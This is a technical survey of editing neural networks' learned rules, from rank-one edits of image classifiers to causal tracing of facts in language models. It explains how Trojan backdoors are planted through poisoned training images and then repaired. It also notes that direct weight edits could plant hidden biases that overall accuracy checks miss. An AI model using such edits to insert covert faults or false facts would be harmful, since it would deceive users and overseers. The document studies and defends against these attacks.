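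A list like this doesn't show which of the dependences are faults. A road is good evidence for a racing car until snow covers it. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about their own edit. They wanted a classifier that recognises vehicles in any weather, so it should treat snow and road alike. If the dataset had classes that only snow identifies, the same edit would be a mistake.

The update cannot make an exception for them, so it treats snow under a van and snow under a skier much the same unless their keys differ. In *Editing a Classifier*, a blog post about the work, the group lists among its open questions how to confine an edit to a particular context and how to change several rules at once. They had tested their edits one at a time.

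They also warned that someone could edit a network's rules directly to plant a fault, for example by changing how a model behaves towards one demographic group. Such a change might be hard to notice. The edits in the synthetic test lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25%, so a routine check of overall accuracy alone would miss them. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) found that research on edited models had largely measured only validation accuracy, and tested how these models perform when the data shift.

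## Later tests of rule editing in classifiers

In the 2021 experiments, editing did better than fine-tuning when both had only a few exemplars, but the researchers checked for side effects only on ordinary test pictures. Later studies tested editing on damaged pictures, other networks and other kinds of failure. None repeated the original tests with the same update, so the evidence on whether the advantage lasts is indirect.

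### Edited classifiers and damaged pictures

For *Edit at your own risk*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory edited VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT), a design that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. They built 136 editing tasks in the 2021 manner, by combining 17 concepts with eight styles. They then damaged the test pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and bad weather, at five strengths each, and measured two differences in accuracy:

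original-task penalty = Acc(edited network, damaged ordinary pictures) − Acc(unedited network, damaged ordinary pictures)

editing-task penalty = Acc(edited network, damaged restyled pictures) − Acc(edited network, undamaged restyled pictures)

Both were negative for every method reported. The first shows that editing makes a classifier somewhat worse at damaged pictures in general. The second is harder to interpret because it doesn't include the unedited network. Any classifier loses accuracy on blurred pictures, so only the differences between methods are informative about the edits.

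One of the baselines extends a 2021 ablation to corrupted pictures. It trains a single layer towards the same features as rewriting does, but lets the weights change in any direction. In VGG16, rewriting lost less accuracy than this baseline on corrupted ImageNet pictures at every strength of corruption, so restricting the direction of the weight changes helped even with the same target features.

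The researchers also tested whether the choice of direction matters. Their "direct low-rank editing" adds a change UVᵀ to one layer, as rewriting does, but finds both U and V by gradient descent, without a key or the second-moment matrix C. They conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone. But on damaged restyled pictures, direct low-rank editing did poorly in both networks, while rewriting had a smaller penalty than fine-tuning many layers. The direction from C may therefore matter more for how well an edit holds up than for whether it works at first.

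Their version of rewriting differed slightly from the original. The code subtracted the average feature vector from the keys, which turns C into a covariance matrix. The update then limits how much the change in output varies from key to key, but does not limit a shift common to all keys. The researchers suspect this made little difference, because normalisation in or near the edited layers keeps the averages small.

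The study also leaves out the strongest 2021 result, in which Santurkar and colleagues made an edit using exemplars from one class and tested it on others. The study's own exemplars included ten pictures from every class in the test, so its results can't show whether an edit carries over to classes that weren't used to make it.

### Choosing how much of an edit to apply

As with the sliders for edited generators, a user can apply only a fraction α of the change from the original weights W to the edited weights W′:

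(1 − α)W + αW′

Scaling a rank-one edit W′ − W = Λdᵀ by α is the same as shortening Λ to αΛ. On the vehicles-on-snow task, accuracy on snow rose with α while accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. The tradeoff curve was roughly concave, so a half-strength edit kept more of both accuracies than the average of the unedited and fully edited models. This held for both single-layer fine-tuning and direct rank-one editing.

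The researchers then combined fine-tuning of one layer with this interpolation and tested it on CLIP, which they adapted to recognize handwritten digits and house numbers and to estimate distances in street scenes. They did not test rewriting, because these tasks have labels instead of pairs of pictures. On undamaged pictures, fine-tuning all layers and interpolating gave the better trade-off for digits and house numbers, while fine-tuning a single late layer did better for distances. On damaged ImageNet pictures, fine-tuning some single layers worked better than fine-tuning all layers in all three tasks, though for digits and house numbers only when α was close to 1. Fine-tuning other single layers worked worse. Changing fewer weights helps on the whole, but the choice of layer can cancel the benefit.

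### Repairing triggers and shortcuts

Snow on a road can confuse a classifier because it is new to it, but other failures come from the training data. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (March 2026) applies rank-one editing to these. In a neural Trojan, an attacker adds a trigger, here a half-transparent logo, to a few training pictures and gives them a wrong label. The trained network then assigns that label to any picture with the logo. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.1% in ImageNet.

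The exemplar is a picture with the logo, which supplies the keys, and a copy with the logo removed, which supplies the values, as in the 2021 edits. The researchers constrain the whole picture, so nobody has to outline the logo. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and the share of marked pictures on which the trigger still worked.

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Trigger works | ImageNet accuracy | Trigger works |
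|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 cleaned picture | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned pictures | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit, final layer, 1 picture | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers, 1 picture | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers, 20 pictures | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

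Editing with one cleaned picture worked better than fine-tuning with 20. The repair also carried over between classes, since the one picture came from a single class and the logo appeared on pictures from many. The 2021 edits had the same advantage, but this setting is easier because the logo looks the same each time, while snow varies. In a network poisoned with logos in several positions, an edit made from a logo in the bottom right corner left the trigger working on 6% of pictures with the logo there and about 9% of pictures with it elsewhere. This is expected, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position.

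Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage here because the researchers retrained only the last convolutional layer. Besides the single cleaned picture, the edit needs ordinary labelled pictures. The software measures accuracy on them after each round and stops if accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, which was three percentage points for the Trojans.

In the second failure, the network learned to use the logo as a shortcut. The researchers put the logo on 60% of the training pictures of one ImageNet class, without changing the label. The network then recognised 91.66% of that class's pictures with the logo and 81.25% without it. Editing the network with one cleaned picture reduced this gap from 10.41 percentage points to 4.17, and editing with 20 reduced it to 2.08. Fine-tuning on 20 pictures did not change the gap and lowered accuracy without the logo to 64.58%.

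Researchers found a naturally occurring shortcut in a collection of skin lesion photographs, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The classifier was 26 points more accurate on benign lesions with patches than on those without. The researchers covered the patches in some pictures with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. Editing the classifier's rule with ten of these pictures cut the gap to 1.5 points, while fine-tuning on 20 cut it to 11.5 points.

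Other repairs were more modest. In Waterbirds, a test set in which the background misleads the classifier about the bird, editing with ten cleaned pictures raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 62.9% to 69.2%. The third failure was feature leakage, tested on pictures of a digit above or below an empty block, where the network's decision depends partly on the block. Editing with one cleaned picture reduced a measure of this dependence from 3.60 to 2.42, while fine-tuning on 20 reduced it to 2.93.

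The paper argues that such repairs are safer than teaching a classifier something new. A network trained on the logo has already produced keys for it, so the key to be edited is a weighted sum of the keys that make up C. A new key may not be, in which case C can't protect the old pairs from the edit. But editors normally sample enough keys to cover every direction, so the key for snow is also a weighted sum of them. The two cases then differ only in how rare the key's direction is.

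### Attribution as a guide to the layer

The "chosen layers" in the table come from a score that estimates how much of the mistake an edit to each layer could undo. The software computes it in three steps:

1. Blend the marked picture x̃ gradually into the cleaned picture x. Along the way, average the gradient of the network's output with respect to each feature hᵢ of the layer, which measures how strongly the output reacts to that feature.
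2. Multiply this average by the change in the feature between the two pictures. The result is the feature's attribution, Mᵢ = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̃)) × (average gradient).
3. Multiply the attributions by the update direction d = C⁻¹k*, and take the overall size of the resulting table, ‖Mdᵀ‖, as the layer's score.

If the logo raises a feature from 1 to 3, removing it changes the feature by −2. If the score of the correct class falls by 2 for each unit of that feature, the feature's attribution is (−2) × (−2) = 4. The software edits the highest-scoring layer, recomputes the layer scores, and may pick a different layer for the next round.

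The paper compares layers on the basis that each layer's attributions add up to the same total, the change in the network's output. With this formula, that is exact only if every feature changes at a steady rate as one picture turns into the other. The third step has another weakness, which is that its score depends on the scale of the layer's inputs. The size of Mdᵀ is the length of M times the length of d, and d changes with that scale. Halving every key and doubling the weights doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it doubles d and therefore the score.

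The case for the score therefore rests on how well it predicts the best layer to edit. To find that layer, the researchers edited each layer of twelve networks in turn. The score picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks (eight candidate layers each), four of five ResNet-34 networks (16 each), and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks (twelve each). That is far better than chance, though the sample is small. Compared with always editing the final layer, choosing the layer by score also roughly halved how often the trigger still worked, although it lowered overall accuracy by another point on ImageNet when the edit used one cleaned picture.

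### Moving a whole class at once

All these edits start from the features of particular pictures. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, replaced them with averages over a class. They compare a pretrained network with the version fine-tuned for a task, and define the class vector of class c as

κ_c = (average final features of class c after fine-tuning) − (average before)

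Subtracting a multiple of κ_c makes the network forget the class. To remove the influence of snow, the method computes one vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from ordinary pictures, and subtracts their difference. It either adds the resulting shift to the activations during each run, if the picture's features are close enough to the class average, or trains a small part of the network to produce the shift permanently.

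The method relies on the classes not interfering with one another. Late in training, each class's features tend to cluster around their average, and the averages spread out evenly. Kim and Do prove that under these conditions one class's vector is nearly at right angles to the other classes' features. They note that classes with varied pictures or noisy labels may not meet these conditions.

They repeated the snow and "iPod" tests on three vision transformers from CLIP, with seven classes of snowy objects and six classes of objects with text. Their "DirMatch" baseline trains the network to match target features, as the 2021 edits did, but without the rank-one restriction. The table gives average accuracy over the classes, with the largest network, L/14, last in each group.

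| Method | Snow: B/16 | B/32 | L/14 | Text: B/16 | B/32 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% | 48.9% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Retraining on labels | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| DirMatch | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 97.7% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Class vector, in activations | 69.7% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 88.9% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Class vector, in weights | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |

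In the two smaller networks, both feature-based methods clearly beat retraining on labels. In the largest network, retraining matched DirMatch on snow and did best on text. DirMatch and the class vectors differed by less than four points on snow, while accuracy varied by about 20 points from class to class, so the snow results don't show which of the two is better.

Kim and Do also varied the amount of data and found that retraining caught up with editing once it used more than about 35% of the available pictures, or roughly seven per class for the snow set. This is the clearest sign that editing beats fine-tuning only when there are very few examples. However, their comparison did not include a rank-one update.

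### Editing along features from a sparse autoencoder

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, took the choice of what to edit from the network itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a list of numbers, most of which are close to zero. Each entry in the list is a feature, and a column of the autoencoder's weights records how much that feature contributes to each of the original units. Flovik trained one on the 512 numbers that enter the final classification layer of a ResNet-18 and, to strengthen or weaken a feature, rescaled that layer's weights:

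w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here i is the class, j the unit, cⱼ the feature's contribution to unit j, and α the strength of the edit. The factor is the same for every class, so weakening a feature permanently scales down the units it uses, each in proportion to the feature's contribution. This is a graded version of switching units off in a generator.

On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, weakening the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely changed accuracy on the other classes. Weakening a "tower" feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall columns, but not churches, which it can recognise in other ways. With 100 classes, the features overlapped more (one responded to babies, boys and girls), and strong edits affected more of the other classes.

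For comparison, Flovik adapted ROME, the method for editing facts in language models. The key k is the activation vector of one church picture. The target v* is the network's own list of class scores for it, with the score for "church" set to −10. The update is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

It has no second-moment matrix, so the weights move along the key itself, with no protection for the outputs of other keys. It also edits the final classification layer, whereas the original method edits a feed-forward layer in the middle of a language model.

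This baseline did as well as SALVE, but the task was poorly suited to showing the harm of leaving out C. The activations entering that layer of a ResNet are never negative, so the inner product of any two pictures' activations is zero or more, and the update lowers the church score of nearly every picture. A lower church score does no harm when the picture shows a dog. The protection C provides would matter for an edit that raises a score or moves pictures from one class to another.

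### Language models as editors

In the newest of these studies, *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) used agents instead of a formula to choose the weight change. These agents are language models that work through a task by calling software tools. Each agent received a request to move a concept, such as a bird species, to another class, to stop the network confusing two classes, or to correct a class that the network misjudges in sketches. It also received five or eight pictures with the desired label and 64 reference pictures whose labels should stay the same.

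The agents saw only how the network responded to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. They could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and change weights up to eight times, without gradients or further training. Ropinski and Kranz scored more than 2,600 attempts on unseen pictures. The net score is the share of targeted pictures that the edit corrected or moved, minus the share of other pictures that it spoiled.

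On networks with standard training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. Ropinski and Kranz then trained networks to be easier to edit, by simulating small edits at each training step and penalising the network when they failed or spread. This raised the averages to 0.74 and 0.72. Most of the gain came where standard networks had been hard to edit. On one confusion task, for instance, Astra's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79.

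The agents' edits resemble the earlier rule edits. Nearly all changed the final classification layer, and Opus's were almost exactly rank one. They add a multiple of a direction d to the weights of the new class and subtract it from those of the old one. For Opus, d mostly follows the difference between the average features of the targeted and the reference pictures, restricted to 2–8% of the units. It does not involve C⁻¹, which the agents could not have computed from their pictures. About 70 pictures give at most 70 independent keys, so a 512-row matrix C estimated from them could not be inverted.

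The first edit lowered accuracy on the full test set by about ten points for Opus and five to ten for Astra. Later edits recovered much of the loss, but the networks still ended three to four points below where they began, whichever way they had been trained. The 2021 experiments allowed a loss of at most 0.25 points. Smaller, openly available models lowered accuracy more, and Gemma-4-26B left its networks 10 to 18 points less accurate.

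### Agreements, and baselines that don't match

In the studies that measured overall accuracy or robustness, edits usually lowered it, though sometimes by very little. The studies also consistently found that, with only a handful of images, using the network's own features works better than training on labels. Their numbers can't be compared further because "fine-tuning" and "rank-one editing" meant something different in each study.

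| Study | What fine-tuning could change | Rank-one update tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Edit at your own risk* | one layer or many, towards features or labels | covariance in place of C |
| *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* | last convolutional layer | C as in 2020, in the final or a chosen layer |
| Kim and Do | parts of one transformer block | none |
| Flovik | no fine-tuning | no C, classification layer |
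| Ropinski and Kranz | no fine-tuning | written by agents, without C |

The only study that used C in its original form compared it with fine-tuning a single layer. The two that tested vehicles on snow again left C out or replaced it with a covariance. As in 2020 and 2021, none of the fine-tuning baselines penalized changes to the network's output on ordinary pictures. Interpolating between old and new weights comes closest to such a penalty, and with it, fine-tuning all of CLIP was hard to beat on two of three tasks.

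## Finding the place to edit, from layer tests to causal tracing

The rank-one update changes one layer, but its derivation holds for any layer, so it can't be used to choose which one to edit. StyleGAN2 has 14 convolutions, and GPT-2 XL, one of the language models that Meng and colleagues edited, has 48 layers. Choosing the wrong layer can weaken an edit or spread it to unrelated cases.

### How the image researchers chose a layer

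Bau and colleagues treated a layer as a memory, and looked for layers where a patch of features produces the same image content with or without its neighbours. To find them, they compared patches rendered in isolation with same-sized patches cropped from complete images.

Their measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. An already trained classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of features. The software then computes the mean μ of these lists for each collection, and the covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together:

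FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The distance is zero when both collections have the same mean and covariance. A low value means that patches drawn alone look, as a group, like patches drawn with their surroundings. It doesn't measure whether any particular patch keeps its object, so the researchers printed examples side by side to show this.

By this test, feature maps 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and maps 4 and higher of Progressive GAN suited editing best. For the dome edits, the researchers changed StyleGAN2's seventh convolution, which turns map 7 into map 8. For the smiles, they changed the ninth, which turns map 9 into map 10. Both are within the range, but the test gives the same range for every edit. It excludes layers where the memory view fails, but does not identify which of the remaining layers controls domes or smiles.

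For the reflections in kitchens, they had instead chosen the layer where the edit reached the lowest loss. They computed that loss on the same pairs of kitchens they had used for the optimization, so the layer with the lowest loss would not necessarily be the one where the edit carried over best to other kitchens.

Santurkar and colleagues used validation pictures to choose both the layer to edit and the training settings. They considered four of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG16 (numbers 8, 10, 11 and 12, counting from zero), three in ResNet-18 and three in ResNet-50. Earlier layers had done worse in their first experiments, for both editing and fine-tuning. They tried editing each layer with five pairs of learning rate and number of steps, which made 20 settings for VGG16. In 2026, researchers proposed an attribution score for classifiers that is meant to predict the best layer before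 any edit is made.

None of these groups had to search for a position within the picture, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and the user had already marked the dome or the snow.

### A fact has a layer and a position

A GPT model is a language model that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called its hidden state. Every layer adds two contributions to the state of token i:

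h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here l is the layer. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only the token's own state. The model makes its prediction from the last token's state after the last layer.

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens. Over 48 layers, that makes 336 hidden states, not counting the input embeddings. Information about Seattle might enter at "Space", at "le", or only at "downtown", where the model produces the answer.

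An editor has to know at which token the model retrieves the fact, because the key comes from one token. A layer's feed-forward weights are the same at every token, so an edit affects any token with a similar key. If the key came from "downtown", the model might also place other landmarks in the new city, since the word occurs in sentences about many buildings. A person editing a church generator can point at a dome, but nothing visible in a sentence shows where the model retrieves "Seattle".

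### Three runs of one sentence

Meng and colleagues searched the grid of states with a method they called causal tracing. It runs the model on the same sentence under three conditions:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the sentence normally, and the software stores every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** The software adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here those of "Space Needle", and lets the model continue. The model has lost much of the information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
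3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The software adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer it replaces the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If restoring a single state brings back "Seattle" although the other subject states are still corrupted, that state carries information that matters for the answer. Write P(o) for the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(o | h(i, l) restored) for its probability after restoration. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one state are

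TE = P(o) − P*(o)

IE(i, l) = P*(o | h(i, l) restored) − P*(o)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

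Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a Gaussian distribution with three times the standard deviation of ordinary input vectors, and repeated each trace with ten samples. The noise has to be strong because, at one standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to compare their states. Also corrupting the token after the subject gave a similar pattern.

### What the traces of 1,000 facts showed

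For the main experiment, the researchers collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes with the correct answer. The average probability of that answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the researchers report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the peaks of the average indirect effect, with layers counted from zero.

| What the researchers restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
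|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

Strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the early site in the middle layers at the subject's last token ("le" in the example). Restoring one state there recovered almost half of the probability that the noise had removed. The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the same peak, where the probability rose only to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points.

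The researchers compared feed-forward and attention outputs by restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, a fifth of the network, because restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer had a negligible effect. The 6.6 points are therefore the effect of restoring a group of layers, and by this measure no single feed-forward layer held a fact.

The best layer also differed from fact to fact. When the researchers picked the most effective state at the subject's last token for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points.

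Restoring a state changes everything that later layers compute from it, so the researchers needed a further test to show which later computations matter. They recorded the feed-forward outputs at a token during the corrupted run, then restored a clean state at that token while holding the later feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference.

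This suggests that an early state at "le" identifies the subject but is of little use until the feed-forward layers above add what the model has stored about it. In higher layers, the state already contains that information. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

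Some of their own examples don't fit this pattern. When the model predicted the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was the first, "Windows". Its prediction that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo did not depend on "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". When it predicted a musician's instrument with low confidence, no stretch of feed-forward layers within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt.

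The early site also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In both models, attention in the first layers at the subject's last token played a larger part than in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers suggested that it may store more of the facts.

### Two lines of ancestry

*GAN Dissection* had already changed a network's internal activations and measured the effect on its output. Causal tracing uses the same basic experiment, and Bau worked on both projects. *GAN Dissection* forced units to zero or to a fixed high value, whereas tracing restores values that the model computed for the clean sentence. Meng and colleagues credit causal mediation analysis for the formal method, and their paper doesn't cite *GAN Dissection*.

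Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug affects the illness directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, treating single neurons and attention heads as mediators.

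"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures how changing a word in a prompt affects a model's preference for "he" or "she". After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave that neuron the value it has for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

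Causal tracing calculates the same kind of indirect effect, with the noisy sentence in place of "nurse" and the clean sentence in place of "man". Meng and colleagues replaced the change of word with noise, took a difference of probabilities instead of a ratio, and used whole hidden states as mediators. They left out the direct effect because they found it noisy and uninformative. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both studies. Vig and colleagues point out that a network is easier to study this way than a patient, because researchers can run the same sentence with and without the treatment.

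### Whether a trace predicts where an edit works

Meng and colleagues thought the success of their edits confirmed the traces. When they applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalized best at layer 18 of the subject's last token, close to the peak found by causal tracing. That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of a single fact shows where to edit that fact.

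They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues had built for testing edits, in which each true statement has a false replacement. For each fact, they measured two quantities at each of several layers:

- **Tracing effect:** the indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect, when the software restores the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. They took the largest value over all tokens.
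- **Rewrite score:** how far a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability p of the false answer, as a share of the possible rise, (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

If editing works best where the fact is stored, the causal tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The researchers then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and reported R², the share of the variation in the score that each regression explains.

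| Predictor of the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer of the edit | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Knowing where a fact traced to therefore added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still reached an average rewrite score of 99%.

The regression is less informative than it looks, because the rewrite score hardly varies. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer the researchers tried except the last, layer 28. The poor result there probably accounts for most of the 94.7%, and the other layers left little variation for any predictor to explain. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with rephrased prompts and with neighbouring subjects, where edits are further from perfect. It also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a localization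 method that sets representations to zero.

Hase and colleagues also considered whether they were comparing the wrong tasks, since tracing restores a true answer while editing inserts a false one. They defined four new editing problems, some closer to tracing, shown here with their example prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
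| Error injection (the original) | ordinary prompt | make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | ordinary prompt | make likely the answer that the model gives under noise |
| Fact erasure | ordinary prompt | make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | ordinary prompt | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | prompt with noise on the subject | make "Spain" likely |

They tested all five problems with ROME, with a successor called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or of five. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain than before. The trace added at most 3.2 points. In fact forcing, the problem closest to tracing, it added about 3 points with fine-tuning, compared with about 1.5 elsewhere. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following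 the trace.

### Why edits work away from the traced layer

This result partly agrees with a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a fact's own trace wouldn't help anyone choose among those layers. But the conjecture covers only the middle of the network, and Hase and colleagues could insert false answers almost anywhere. They suggested that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers over five or ten others. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

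Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggested how a rank-one edit can make a layer respond to a difference between subjects that had no effect before. The matrix that ROME edits has many more inputs than outputs, so it ignores many input directions. Subjects may still differ along some of these directions, and the edit can connect such a direction to the output.

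An edit can change a fact in a layer that never stored it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (0, 1), so it ignores the first input. If the Eiffel Tower gives the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum gives (−1, 0), the output is 0 for both, and the layer neither distinguishes the buildings nor stores their locations. Adding (1, 0) to the weights, which is a rank-one change, makes the output 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. The edit succeeds if later layers turn that difference into a different city.

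The same thing can mislead researchers who replace only part of an activation. If we overwrite the Colosseum key's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the Eiffel Tower's, the key changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output of the original weights then rises from 0 to 1, although the layer returned 0 for both buildings. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway, and show that such replacements correspond approximately to rank-one edits. Their work explains how ROME can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but it doesn't show that every successful edit works this way.

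*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence from GPT-2 XL, using ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. The researchers converted the hidden state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In the original model, a word linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. Editing layer 7, which the causal trace pointed to for this fact, gave similar results.

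Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the converse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and shifted those activations to make the model more truthful. Shifting 16 random heads in the same way was much less effective, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

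Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed shift with one optimized for the chosen heads. With optimized shifts, the 16 random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training the whole model for truthfulness. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. The comparison with random heads had been misleading because the fixed shift suited the selected heads, having been computed from their activations.

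This weakens the argument that ROME's success confirms the traces, though the two cases differ. Wang and Veitch studied attention heads and a broad behaviour, and they identified the heads with a classifier trained on activations, not with causal tracing. Researchers could run a similar test for facts by optimizing an edit separately at each layer and then comparing the layers. ROME already optimizes its new value for the layer it edits, which may be one reason it works at so many layers.

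### Tracing in newer models

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues traced six language models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of three designs. In each model, they edited the six consecutive layers whose indirect effects had the largest sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects were strongest in layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4, much earlier than the peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL. A good layer to edit in one model is therefore a poor guide to another, and tracing gives a quick first estimate for each.

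The layer where causal tracing peaks can depend on the wording of the prompt. When Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings, the peak fell at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, "is located in downtown" gave layer 18 and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" gave layer 14. The prompts are few and hand-picked, but if one layer stored the fact, the peak should stay there when only the phrasing changes. They suggest that the peak may reflect the form of the sentence as well as the fact.

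*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules, which a model can express as a formula, a description in words or particular instances. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, formulas and descriptions had their largest effects in earlier layers, and instances in middle layers. The researchers used these results to choose which group of layers to edit for each form, since an edit in one place may change the formula without changing the instances.

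*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) directly compares tracing with editing. Masked diffusion models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, whereas GPT models write from left to right. Park and Jo paired two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size and depth. Tracing found the early site in all four models, in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, though the peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

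They then made the edits at different positions and layers, writing 500 facts at once with MEMIT. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, still worked well at its first token, and did much worse at any token after the subject. Tracing had therefore identified the right position. Hase and colleagues had also credited tracing with showing that this token matters, but noted that nobody had tested the link fact by fact.

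The agreement was looser for layers. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers, and the best ones overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose each model's layers by measuring how well edits worked there, as Santurkar and colleagues had done for image classifiers five years earlier.

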